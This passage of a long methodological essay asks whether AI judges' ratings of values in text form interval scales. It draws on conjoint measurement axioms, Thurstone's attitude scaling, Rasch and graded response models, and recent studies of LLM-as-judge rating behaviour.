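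**Solvability.** The axiom requires that, given a text with any firmness and delay, a text with any other level of firmness can be made to tie with it by choosing the right delay. The same must hold with firmness and delay swapped. For example, a "should" answer must tie with (must, none) at some delay. Delay suits this axiom well because a researcher can change it by a day or an hour, whereas English has far fewer steps between "should" and "must". Theorists usually weaken the axiom so that it applies only where the two texts are close enough for a match to exist.

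Under the **Archimedean axiom**, no step in one ingredient is infinitely larger than a step in the other. A judge who let any increase in firmness outweigh any delay, however long, would violate it. No finite experiment can test this axiom directly, because a delay longer than those tested might have outweighed the increase in firmness.

Independence alone isn't enough because, as Luce and Suppes point out, some sets of curves that don't cross still can't be turned into parallel straight lines by stretching the axes. Double cancellation excludes those sets. With three or more ingredients, a suitably generalised independence axiom implies double cancellation, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately. Adding a third ingredient, such as how many colleagues can contest the shares, would therefore let researchers test only that axiom, but they would need many more texts.

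Here too the numbers come from counting equal steps. The difference between no delay and a week can serve as the unit. A level of firmness is one unit from "could" if that level with no delay ties with "could" and a week. The next level is one unit further if, with no delay, it ties with the level just found and a week, and so on. If the axioms hold, any other scores that fit have the form rf + s and rg + t, with the same positive r, so each ingredient has an interval scale and the two scales share a unit. A text from outside the grid can get a score if the judge finds that it ties with a text on the grid.

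Equally spaced scores fit Judge P's nine ranks, but scores of 0, 2 and 4.5 for the three delays fit just as well. A 3 by 3 grid can show that equal gaps are possible, but only a grid with more levels, or with exact ties, can determine the relative sizes of the gaps.

The same data can also be represented multiplicatively. If sums of f and g reproduce the judge's order, so do products of e^f and e^g. Equal differences in the additive version become equal ratios in the multiplicative version. The judge's comparisons establish which steps match, but the researcher chooses to represent matching steps as equal differences rather than equal ratios.

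If the test fails, no relabelling of the scores would make firmness and delay combine by addition in this judge's ordering. The judge may have no consistent sense of how large a step in fairness is. But the ingredients may also interact. For example, a long delay might make a firm recommendation look careless. In that case, the intensity of fairness could still have equal gaps that some other pair of ingredients would reveal. Repeating the test with different ingredients would help to separate these explanations.

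### Error and luck

The axioms describe a judge who makes no random errors, but a real judge may violate double cancellation by accident. If all three comparisons in the axiom should go the same way, and the judge gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, a violation will appear on 9% of grids even though the judge has a perfect interval scale.

Repeating the comparisons reduces random error, and the margins between scores help in judging whether error explains any violations that remain. For Judge P, (should, none) beats (could, week) by 3 to 2, (must, week) beats (should, month) by 8 to 7, and (must, none) beats (could, month) by 6 to 4. The third margin is the sum of the other two, as it is for any additive scores, so the third comparison, which decides whether the axiom holds, should be the clearest. If a judge is confident about the first two and reliably reverses the third,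 random error is a poor explanation.

For larger tables, Karabatsos (2001) developed a statistical test. It uses observed proportions, such as how often each text wins, to estimate the underlying probabilities, assuming the axioms hold. A proportion that differs from its estimate by more than chance would explain counts as a violation. Domingue (2014) improved the method, tried it on simulated data and applied it to a reading test whose designers meant it to have equal intervals. Kyngdon (2011) used Karabatsos's approach to check another table of reading data, with readers arranged by ability and questions by difficulty. The axioms held only after Kyngdon rearranged the table in a way that contradicted the published reading scale's question difficulties.

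A small grid can also pass by luck. Nine texts form 36 pairs, and independence determines the order of 27 of them once the order of the rows and of the columns is known. Without ties, 42 rankings of the nine texts are compatible with a given order of rows and columns, and 36 of these satisfy double cancellation, so a judge who picked one of the 42 at random would pass 86% of the time. In a 4 by 4 grid, the corresponding number of rankings is 24,024, but additive scores exist for only 6,660 of them, or 28%.

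Several studies tested the cancellation axioms on sets of six attitude statements and found them satisfied, but Michell (1994) calculated that with six statements, a random order had a 59% chance of passing. When Kyngdon and Richards (2007) used eight statements, double cancellation failed. These studies inferred the order of the gaps from which statements people preferred, so they aren't direct precedents for ratings of fairness in a text. But they are closer than experiments on loudness or brightness, where tests of additivity have had more success.

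### Does anyone need to test this?

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that most of psychology skips the step of testing whether an attribute such as intelligence is quantitative. He considers this an empirical question, and the answer may be no. Psychometricians, who build and analyse psychological tests, usually assume that the answer is yes and go straight to estimating numbers. Michell called this pathological because the discipline leaves the hypothesis untested and hides the fact that it does so. The online textbook chapter *Measurement Theory* notes that the psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma recognised that taking Michell's position seriously would require major changes in psychology.

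Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) replied that psychometrics does test the hypothesis, though only together with other assumptions, as in every science. A model that places people and questions on a continuous scale predicts a pattern of answers, and if the predictions fail, the assumption that the attribute is quantitative may be wrong. Their point about other assumptions seems right, and it applies to the conjoint axioms too, since these may fail because of the chosen ingredients. But a good fit is evidence for equal gaps only if a model with unequal gaps would have fitted worse. Researchers dispute whether the Rasch model, the usual candidate, meets that standard.

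Other critics doubt that the axioms are of practical use. In 1992 Norman Cliff wrote of a "revolution that never happened". Almost thirty years after Luce and Tukey, few psychologists had applied their theory, partly because the mathematics was difficult and partly because the theory had no good account of error. Later statistical methods have at least partly dealt with error. Günter Trendler raises a more basic objection, that nobody can control psychological attributes well enough to build a series of equal steps. To do so, an experimenter has to produce the attribute in controlled amounts and keep everything else fixed, as physicists do with weights and currents.

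This objection is weaker for AI judges of texts than for people. A researcher can change "should" to "must" without changing any other word. The same model can judge the same pair thousands of times with no memory of its earlier verdicts. With some models, researchers can also read the probability of each verdict directly, as Wasson and colleagues did with moral violations. The objection still applies to the text, since changing one word may affect politeness or plausibility as well as fairness. Researchers could check for that by having the judge rate those qualities too.

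### Tests on AI outputs

No published study appears to have tested the joining axiom or double cancellation on value ratings of AI outputs. Perrier proposes representational measurement theory, which uses such axioms, as one of the foundations for measuring AI systems, with relations such as "is at least as capable as" replacing "is at least as long as". But this is a research programme and contains no data from judges.

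Existing checks of AI judges test only how they order texts. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines two kinds of inconsistency. In one, a judge rates text x above text y but doesn't prefer x in a direct comparison, or rates them equally but prefers one. In the other, the judge's direct comparisons violate transitivity. A judge like Q in the grid above could pass both checks.

Other researchers fit models that have equal gaps built in. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to language models' ratings of hate speech and compared the resulting scale with one from human raters. The comments' scores on the two scales had a rank correlation of 0.916. That is strong agreement, but a rank correlation depends only on order, so it isn't evidence that the gaps match. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data,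 which can reverse estimated effects, and that collecting more data doesn't correct this. It recommends a Rasch model that doesn't assume equal steps between the points of the rating scale. The model still assumes a continuous scale beneath the ratings, which is the assumption Michell wants tested.

A direct test would take only 6,000 short judgments. A grid with five levels of firmness and five delays has 25 texts, which form 300 pairs, and the judge would compare each pair ten times in each order of presentation. The grid contains 100 smaller 3-by-3 grids, each of which allows a test of double cancellation, although these tests overlap and so aren't independent. If the axioms held, researchers could also use the grid to check the judge's direct ratings. Suppose the grid placed three texts at 0, 2 and 4, and the same judge rated them 1, 5 and 6 out of 10. The two gaps would be equal on the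 scale derived from the comparisons, but in the ratings the first gap would be four times the second.

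## Do direct ratings have equal steps?

A judge may not treat the steps on a rating scale as equal, even though the numbers look evenly spaced. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1920s, when they first asked people to judge how strongly a text expresses an attitude.

### Eleven piles of statements

In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a sorting task that closely resembles rating how strongly an output expresses a value. Two or three hundred people each received a stack of cards, each with one statement about an issue such as war or prohibition. They sorted the cards into eleven piles, from the most strongly affirmative to the most strongly negative, so that the piles seemed evenly spaced. Only the two end piles and the middle one, for neutral statements, had labels. The sorters had to judge the attitude each statement expressed and ignore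 their own opinions. Psychologists call this the method of equal-appearing intervals.

In *The Measurement of Attitude*, Thurstone and Chave (1929) had 300 people sort 130 statements about the church into piles by how favourable each statement was to it. A statement's scale value was its median position, and its ambiguity was the width of the range that held the middle half of its placements. "I don't believe church-going will do anyone any harm" had a scale value of 5.3 and an ambiguity of only 0.7. Another statement credited the church with a good influence on uneducated people but no value for educated ones. Its placements spread over eight piles, and Thurstone and Chave dropped it because of its high ambiguity, 3.6. They found that statements that make two claims, as this one does, are usually ambiguous.

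The median uses little more than the order of the piles, so the claim that piles 2 and 3 are as far apart as piles 7 and 8 depends on sorters being told to space the piles evenly and being able to do so. Thurstone and Chave aimed for an interval scale. In a passage that *Thurstone's Minimalist Maps* quotes, they place the zero arbitrarily at one end and use the equal-appearing interval as the unit.

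The scale values were very stable. Doubling the number of sorters from 150 to 300 changed them by 0.074 of a pile on average. But 300 people who all made the same piles too wide would produce equally stable values. Sorters also had nowhere to put a statement that seemed more extreme than the rest of the last pile. More than half of them put one statement in the first pile, so Thurstone and Chave had to extend its curve beyond the data to estimate its position. A rating scale that stops at 10 has the same problem, since two texts that both get a 10 may differ a lot. In the summary of *The Measurement of Attitude*, Thurstone wrote that he and Chave were "not at all sure that the method we have used is theoretically correct".

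### Judges who take sides

Thurstone proposed one demanding test, in which militarists and pacifists sort the same statements separately and researchers compare the two sets of scale values. The two sets should match, because an attitude scale must not depend on the opinions of the people who build it, just as a yardstick must not change length when it is used on a rug or a picture.

If both groups use equal steps, one group's ratings should convert into the other's by a formula ax + b, since the groups may differ in their zero and their unit. A curved relation would mean at least one group's steps are unequal. A straight line is weaker evidence that the steps are equal, because both groups could stretch the same part of the scale.

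Hinckley (1932), in *The Influence of Individual Opinion on Construction of An Attitude Scale*, ran this test with 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans. He recruited 600 white and 250 Black students and divided the white students by their own attitudes. The scale values from hostile white students correlated at 0.980 with those from sympathetic white students and at 0.935 with those from Black students.

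Such correlations can be high even when two sets of values are spaced differently. The whole numbers from 1 to 11 have a correlation of 0.974 with their squares, although the gaps between neighbouring squares grow from 3 to 21. Hinckley also checked the shape of the relation between the two white groups. It was close to a straight line, and the differences between the groups didn't vary along the scale.

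However, Hinckley had first discarded every sorter who put 30 or more statements in one pile, because he assumed they were careless. He noted that this bunching was especially common among the Black students. Someone with a strong stake in the issue might sincerely find many of the statements equally hostile, so the rule may have removed the people whose scales differed most from the others.

Carl Hovland and Muzafer Sherif returned to Hinckley's statements in 1952 and kept the sorters whom his rule would have excluded. *Reference scale and placement of items with the own categories procedure* reports that they found people with widely different stands placed some statements differently, especially the supposedly neutral ones. A shift in the middle is a serious problem for equal steps. Suppose one sorter puts a neutral statement in pile 6 and another puts it in pile 3, while both put the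 most extreme statements in piles 1 and 11. The gaps on either side of the neutral statement are 5 and 5 for the first sorter but 2 and 8 for the second, and no change of zero or unit can turn one pair into the other.

Later researchers disagreed about how far the problem extends. Webb surveyed the literature and concluded that strong attitudes affect the sorting under certain conditions. Harry Upshaw argued in the 1960s that a judge's own position works as an anchor, changing the range of opinion the judge has in mind and therefore the zero and unit of the scale. If Upshaw was right, the steps could still be equal, but the same pile number would mean different things to different judges. *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (1958) reports that when people judge weights, an anchor at or just beyond the end of the series pulls their judgments towards it, while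 a distant anchor pushes them away and squeezes them together.

### Ratings that heap on a few numbers

Researchers can repeat Thurstone's test with AI judges by changing the model. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to rate, from 1 to 9, fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings. All three tasks resemble rating value intensity because the judge has to say how strongly a text expresses something.

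The ratings clustered on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Scores that Licht and colleagues derived from human paired comparisons did not cluster this way, and different models' ratings clustered on different numbers, so the texts can't fully explain the pattern. One likely cause is that some numbers are much more common than others in training data. In one large collection of such text, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" appear about 1 million times each.

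Agreement between models varied widely. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, two of the Qwen models reached 0.90 on the advertisements. The smallest Qwen model and the smaller Llama model reached only 0.08 on fear of immigration.

Gaps between ratings are hard to interpret when the ratings heap on a few numbers. If a judge uses only 1, 6 and 8, its smallest possible step up from 1 is to 6, and that step counts as 5 points only because the judge skips the four numbers in between. Texts with the same rating have a gap of zero, even if the judge would consistently prefer one of them in a direct comparison.

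Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found a similar problem with ratings of answer quality. They had 12 models rate answers ten times each, with some randomness in the output. Even the most consistent models gave their most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Most ratings were close to the top of the scale, even for answers that had lost a comparison with another answer. Some of these answers may have been good. But if a judge gives 8, 9 or 10 to answers that vary widely in quality, a step there covers a larger difference in quality than a step lower down.

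### What a weighted average assumes

A language model doesn't produce only a single number. Before it writes its rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including the digits 1 to 9. Licht and colleagues multiply each rating by its probability and add up the results:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + ... + 9 × P(9)

If a model gives 6 a probability of 0.5, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the text's score is 3.0 + 2.1 + 1.6 = 6.7. Its plain rating would be 6, the same as every other text for which 6 is the most likely number.

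Weighting tended to bring the ratings closer to the human results for grandstanding and for all but one of the settings with advertisements. Girrbach and colleagues found that weighted ratings matched or beat plain ratings on a 10-point scale for most of their models, but weighting failed for one model that didn't follow the prompt.

The formula assumes equal steps, though. It multiplies by the labels themselves, so it treats the gap from 6 to 7 as equal to the gap from 7 to 8. A different spacing can change the order of two texts. Suppose the judge puts all its probability on 6 for text X, and splits it equally between 3 and 8 for text Y. The weighted scores are 6 and 5.5, so X is ahead. If we square the labels, which keeps their order, X gets 36 and Y gets (9 + 64) / 2 = 36.5, so Y is ahead. Weighted scores have more decimal places than the original ratings, but that isn't evidence that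 the steps are equal.

The formula can also turn a judge's doubt into a middle score. Y gets a 5.5 although the judge gave no probability to a 5 or a 6. That may be reasonable if the judge is unsure which of two readings of the text is right, but it isn't the same as judging that Y expresses the value moderately.

Weighting has little effect when a model puts almost all its probability on one number. Llama-3.3-70B did this, so its weighted scores stayed clustered around a few values. Without examples in the prompt, it ranked the advertisements almost as well as Qwen-2.5-72B. Its rank correlation with the human results was 0.89, and Qwen's was 0.91. These correlations don't show that Llama's typical error was more than twice as large, at 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for Qwen.

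Direct ratings can also be better at ranking texts than at measuring the distances between them. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B ranked the statements about grandstanding better with weighted ratings than with paired comparisons (0.66 against 0.56), but the weighted ratings had a larger typical error (0.29 against 0.19). Part of the reason may be that Licht and colleagues used the same statistical model to derive scores from the human comparisons and from Qwen's, which gives paired comparisons an advantage on distances.

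### The same answers on thirteen ranges

If ratings were interval measurements, changing the range would be like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A judge who moved from a 0 to 5 range to a 0 to 100 range would multiply every rating by 20. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this by having GPT-5-mini rate 2,284 of its own answers on each of thirteen numerical ranges, with the same criteria each time. They then converted every rating to a 0 to 100 scale according to its position between the lowest and highest permitted numbers.

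On average across the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of ratings differed by more than 10 points from the rating on the 0 to 5 range, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Some of these differences may be the ordinary variation between runs that Girrbach and colleagues observed. Rounding also contributes, because whole-number ratings from 0 to 5 are 20 points apart after conversion.

Of two further sets of tasks, the one with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, had a rate of 11.8%, and the one requiring more judgment, such as writing, had a rate of 19.9%. But Arena-Hard, a set of challenging user requests in the second group, had a rate of only 9.9%, and the highest rate, 26.0%, was for IFEval, which is also in the second group but tests explicit instructions. Without IFEval, the second group's average is still 17.9%. Rating value intensity presumably requires judgment too, but none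 of the tasks asked for ratings of values.

Neither noise nor a different zero and unit can easily explain the changes in the average scores:

| Range given to the judge | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard minus MATH-500 | MATH-500 minus LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 86.5 | 85.1 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 85.2 | 79.4 | 3.1 | 5.8 |

The first gap is almost eight times the second on the 0 to 5 range, but about half the second on the 0.3 to 0.7 range. A conversion of the form ax + b multiplies both gaps by the same number, so it can't produce this change. The judge might be using a different conversion for each kind of task, but then gaps between tasks would mean nothing on either range.

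Some ranges with odd upper limits did far worse. In a separate experiment, Kim, Kim and colleagues compared further ranges with a 0 to 100 baseline. On a range from 6 to 7, 16.0% of ratings moved by more than 10 points. On 3.7 to 4.7 the figure was 59.2%, and on 6.2 to 7.2 it was 81.5%. The judge's favourite numbers explain much of the difference:

| Range | Most frequent rating | Share of answers | Converted to 0 to 100 |
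|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

GPT-5-mini seems to have used 7.0 as a convenient number for a very good answer, although the range went up to 7.2. An odd upper limit has little effect on ratings if it is close to a number the judge often uses. For example, on a range from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge often chose 2.0, which converts to about 95, and only 12.1% of ratings moved by more than 10 points.

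A judge that treats 7.0 as the top of the range could still have equal steps, since its ratings could be converted with 7.0 in place of 7.2 as the maximum. But the counts in the table rule out any conversion of the form ax + b, because such a conversion always turns equal ratings into equal ratings. GPT-5-mini gave 1,801 answers a 5.0 on the first range, but on the last range it gave no single rating to more than 1,335 answers. So at least 466 of those 1,801 answers got a different rating on the last range from the group's most common one. The judge either rounded away real differences on the 0 to 5 range or introduced new ones on the last range. In both cases, the gaps between its raw numbers depend on the range.

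### Is the judgment itself unstable?

The judgment behind these ratings may be steadier than the numbers a judge reports. Kim, Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the highest permitted number to any fully correct or excellent answer. On the 6.2 to 7.2 range, the share of MATH-500 ratings more than 10 points from the 0 to 5 baseline then fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For those answers, the judge had apparently reached the same verdict before the instruction was added, but expressed it with a different number.

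That is still little evidence about the steps in between. After the new instruction, 95.4% of the MATH-500 answers got the maximum, so the experiment mainly shows that the judge can consistently recognise a correct solution. On Arena-Hard, where quality is more a matter of degree, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. GPT-5-mini may distinguish degrees of quality consistently but convert them into numbers poorly, or it may not distinguish them consistently at all. Ratings alone can't easily separate these explanations, which is one reason to ask for comparisons instead, as VALUEFLOW does after testing ratings against rankings.

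The effect also depends on the judge. Changing the range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved 5.3% of ratings by more than 10 points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. These tests used science and mathematics questions, so they don't show how well the better judges would do on fairness or tradition. The language of the instructions also matters. When GPT-5-mini rated the English answers from Arena-Hard on the 0.74–1.48 range, the share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points rose from 28.8% to 53.8% with Korean instructions.

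### Studies of scale length disagree

The best range for direct ratings may depend on what is being rated. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement between the average human and average model ratings with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one group consistently gives higher numbers. Overall agreement was highest on 0 to 5 (0.853), followed by 0 to 100 (0.840) and 0 to 10 (0.805). The order was the same for moral decisions, the items closest to value judgments, but 0 to 10 was best for open-ended chat questions.

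*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found slightly smaller errors with finer scales. Ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and the researchers converted the ratings to the 1 to 7 scale that human raters had used. The average error per sentence was 0.44 points with scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100, and 0.55 points with scales of 1 to 7 and -3 to 3.

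The two studies measured different things. Li, Zhao and colleagues asked people to use every scale and allowed fractions on all of them, so only the range changed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also changed how fine the models' scales were, kept the human scale fixed, and didn't test 0 to 5. Girrbach and colleagues compared ratings of pairs of answers with GPT-4's preferences, and their results suggest that a longer scale involves a trade-off. When Llama 70B used a 1 to 10 scale instead of 1 to 5, ties fell from 42.5% to 27.1% of pairs, but the share of pairs it ranked the opposite way from GPT-4 rose from 7.4% to 11.7%.

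None of these studies tests whether the steps between ratings are equal. A model's ratings can closely match those of people whose own steps are unequal. A finer scale only adds more numbers, and their spacing remains unknown unless researchers estimate where one category ends and the next begins.

Value scores often use scales with negative numbers, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study suggests that such scales can distort ratings. Subtracting 4 from every number on a 1 to 7 scale gives a scale from -3 to 3, so ratings on an interval scale should be the same after conversion. But models using the -3 to 3 scale overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, although detailed instructions reduced the effect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the scale. A harmless sentence rated 0 for that reason would convert to a 4 out of 7 for toxicity.

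The reverse conversion, from a 0 to 10 scale to a -10 to +10 scale, can change what a rating means. Suppose a judge rating fairness gives a 0 to a text that has nothing to do with it. The conversion turns that 0 into a -10, the score for a text that strongly opposes fairness.

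## Can a measurement model turn ratings into an interval scale?

Ratings with unequal steps can still contain information about distances. A measurement model treats each rating as evidence about a text's unobserved, or latent, score. From many ratings, it estimates how strict each judge is and how much higher a text's latent score must be for a judge to give it a 3 instead of a 2, or a 4 instead of a 3. Georg Rasch published the best-known model of this kind in 1960, for tests with questions of varying difficulty. Later versions also account for the strictness of judges.

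### The four terms

The many-facet Rasch model, which *Rating the Raters* fitted to AI judges, compares each rating category k with the category just below it:

log odds of k over k - 1 = θ - δ - α - τₖ

The left side is the natural logarithm of the probability of k divided by the probability of k - 1. The right side has four terms, all in logits:

- θ is the text's latent score.
- δ is the difficulty of the item, meaning the question the judge answers. "Does this answer let colleagues contest the result?" is probably more difficult than "Does this answer mention fairness?", because a text needs a higher latent score to do equally well on it.
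- α is the judge's severity. A stricter judge needs a higher latent score to give the same rating.
- τₖ is the threshold for category k. When θ - δ - α equals τₖ, the judge is equally likely to choose k and k - 1.

Suppose two judges use a scale from 1 to 4 to rate the fairness of an answer about the bonus. The answer has a latent score of 1 and the item has a difficulty of 0. The thresholds between adjacent ratings are -2 (1 to 2), 1 (2 to 3) and 3 (3 to 4). The strict judge has a severity of 1 and the lenient judge -1.

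For the strict judge, the log odds of a 3 over a 2 are 1 - 0 - 1 - 1 = -1, so a 2 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3. For the lenient judge they are 1 - 0 + 1 - 1 = 1, so a 3 is 2.7 times as likely as a 2. The same calculation for the other steps gives these probabilities:

| Judge | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9% | 66% | 24% | 1% | 2.2 |
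| Lenient | less than 1% | 21% | 57% | 21% | 3.0 |

The judges usually give the text different ratings, but the model adjusts for their severity and produces a single score for the text. The thresholds are also unevenly spaced, so a rating of 2 covers three logits (from -2 to 1) while a rating of 3 covers two (from 1 to 3).

Without this correction, a model whose answers happen to go to a lenient judge can outrank a better one, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* points out. But the correction works only if the judges rate some of the same answers. If one judge sees only model X's answers and another only model Y's, a high average for X could mean that X is fairer or that its judge is more lenient.

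The latent scores form an interval scale by construction. Adding 5 to every text's score and every judge's severity changes none of the predictions, so the zero is arbitrary. A gap of one logit multiplies the odds of the higher of two neighbouring ratings by 2.7 everywhere on the scale. But equal gaps in logits may not be equal gaps in fairness as the judge sees it.

### When judges differ in more than severity

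A judge's severity shifts all of that judge's ratings in the same direction. It can't describe a judge who reacts more sharply than others to the same difference between texts. The graded response model allows for this by adding a discrimination parameter, a:

P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - bₖ)))

Here bₖ is the latent score at which the judge has an even chance of giving k or more. Suppose judge G has a discrimination of 1 and b₃ = 0, while judge H has a discrimination of 2 and b₃ = 1. For a text with a latent score of 1, the log odds of getting at least a 3 are 1 from G and 0 from H. For a text with a latent score of 3, they are 3 from G and 4 from H. G is more lenient with the weaker text and H with the stronger one, so neither judge is stricter for every text.

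The graded response model lets discrimination vary, which breaks the independence axiom of additive conjoint measurement. *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) explains that the Rasch model needs only separate effects that add up, and that letting discrimination vary makes those effects interact. The graded response model can describe more judges, but it loses its direct link to the theory that would justify treating equal gaps on the scale as equal differences in strength.

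The two models also treat thresholds differently. In the graded response model, thresholds must increase, because a judge can't be more likely to give at least a 4 than at least a 3. The Rasch model compares neighbouring ratings, so its thresholds can be out of order, which is a sign that the judges aren't using the categories as intended. Users of the Rasch model generally treat a poor fit as information about the items or the judges rather than a reason to switch to a more flexible model.

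Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, chose the graded response model because they expected discrimination to vary between prompts. They had seven AI judges rate texts and images using the original instructions and three versions slightly altered with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They first checked whether a judge's latent scores were stable across the versions, and whether at least 70% of the variance in those scores reflected real differences between the rated items. They compared only the judges that passed both checks with people. Both checks test reliability, and a judge with very unequal steps between ratings could pass them.

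### Nine AI judges and ten questions about hate speech

*Rating the Raters* used a dataset of social media comments. The dataset's creators had already built a Rasch scale of hatefulness from the ratings of 11,143 people. The scale's ten items run from mild to extreme. They include whether a comment is disrespectful, insults a group, dehumanizes it, or calls for violence or genocide, and the last is whether the comment is hate speech overall. Every item except the last has five possible answers. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, rated up to 5,990 comments on these items.

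The researchers built one scale from the AI ratings alone and compared it with the human scale. The comments fell in a similar order on both scales (rank correlation 0.916), but the items were spaced differently. With the scales aligned at the sentiment item, the gaps between the respect, attack and insult items were similar on both. The dehumanizing, violence and genocide items were much further apart on the AI scale.

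A different zero and unit can't explain this, because they would change every gap by the same factor, not just the gaps at one end of the scale. Two items also changed rank.

One reason seems to be that the AI judges read the extreme items more literally. About 88% of the people and about 88% of the AI judges said that one comment about disabled people was violent, but 75% of the people said it called for genocide, compared with only 11% of the AI judges.

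The thresholds for dehumanizing, violence and genocide were badly out of order, and the items on insult and status each had one step out of order. Suppose, for example, that the threshold from "disagree" to "neither" is 1 and the threshold from "neither" to "agree" is -1. "Neither" is then more likely than "disagree" only above 1, and more likely than "agree" only below -1, so it is never the most likely answer. The judge in effect jumps from "disagree" to "agree", but numbering the answers 2, 3 and 4 counts that jump as two steps. People had trouble with some of these items too. In the original collection, the genocide item had been reduced to two answers because its five didn't work properly for human raters.

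Agreement between the AI judges gave little sign of this problem, since judges who all skip the same middle categories can agree very well. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.758 on the violence item, compared with 0.697 for people.

### How stable is a judge's severity?

To compare the judges' severity, the researchers fixed the comments and items at their positions on the human scale. All nine AI models were less severe than the median person, which here means they were quicker to mark a comment as hateful. They also differed from each other. Llama's severity was 1.09 logits below GPT-5.4's, so its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times as high for the same comment and item.

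Reversing the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, significantly raised the severity of four models: MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and Llama. The odds of the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax and 1.84 for GPT-OSS. These four models had the lowest scores of the nine on an index of general capability. When the models answered each item in a separate prompt, MiniMax's severity fell from -0.40 to -1.03.

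Such shifts don't matter much for the gaps between texts if they affect every text equally, because they cancel when one score is subtracted from another. But a judge's severity also depended on what it was rating. It differed significantly from its usual level in 30 of 90 combinations of judge and item, and in 82 of 126 combinations of judge and target group. For example, all nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their overall severity predicted. The gap between two comments about different groups therefore depends partly on the judge.

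### What carries over to values

None of these thresholds or severities applies directly to fairness or tradition. Hate speech ranges fairly naturally from disrespect to calls for genocide, and the collection includes items for different parts of that range. A typical value rating has only one question about each text. If one judge answers it once per text, the model cannot separate the text's score from the judge's severity or check the spacing of the scale.

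A comparable instrument for fairness would need several items, such as whether an answer applies the same rule to everyone, explains the calculation, and lets colleagues contest the result. But fairness has several parts, and if judges weigh them differently, their ratings would violate the assumption of a single latent score.

The methods and warnings still apply here. Thresholds can reveal that a judge skips some ratings, which can happen even when agreement and rank correlation are high. A judge that rates ten or nineteen values in one prompt may become stricter or more lenient when the values appear in a different order. Researchers could also check whether a judge rates fairness as strictly in advice on pay as in advice on family disputes. If it doesn't, a difference in average fairness ratings between the two topics may come from the judge.

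### Does a good fit show equal gaps?

Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, argue that the Rasch model applies conjoint measurement to judges or test-takers who make errors. Consider a table of test results with a row for each person and a column for each question, where each cell holds the probability of a correct answer. Under the Rasch model, the log odds in each cell are the sum of a row score and a column score, as conjoint measurement requires. Perline and colleagues conclude that if the model holds, people and questions both have interval scales with a common unit.

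They tried this on nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had finished school, and on an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish recruits. For each data set, a computer program searched for the order-preserving transformation that made the table most nearly additive, without assuming log odds. The resulting scores for people correlated with the Rasch scores at 0.997 for the prisoners and 0.990 for the recruits. This suggests that log odds were close to the best choice, though the program would have found a best choice even if no transformation worked well.

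For the prisoners, none did. The overall fit statistic was 0.91, where the model predicts about 1, so the data seemed to fit, if anything, too well. But double cancellation failed in 24% of the informative tests, compared with 11% for the recruits. The difficulties of six of the nine facts also changed between prisoners with low and high scores. Some of the cancellation tests probably failed by chance, since one group in the table had only 15 people. Still, a researcher who looked only at the overall fit would have missed the problem.

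Researchers can also make a model fit by discarding whatever doesn't fit it. Michell (2008) objects in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that test designers usually start with a large pool of questions and remove those that fit badly. He argues that with enough effort they could find questions to fit any model. The same objection would apply to value ratings if researchers kept only the prompts, items and AI judges that fit the Rasch model.

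Vessonen argues in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* that a good fit to the Rasch model is evidence for an interval scale, because the probabilities the model predicts satisfy the cancellation axioms. The evidence is not conclusive, because fit tests can miss some kinds of misfit. This seems right, and the prisoner data show why the cancellation tests are worth running separately.

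### What if the judge made no errors?

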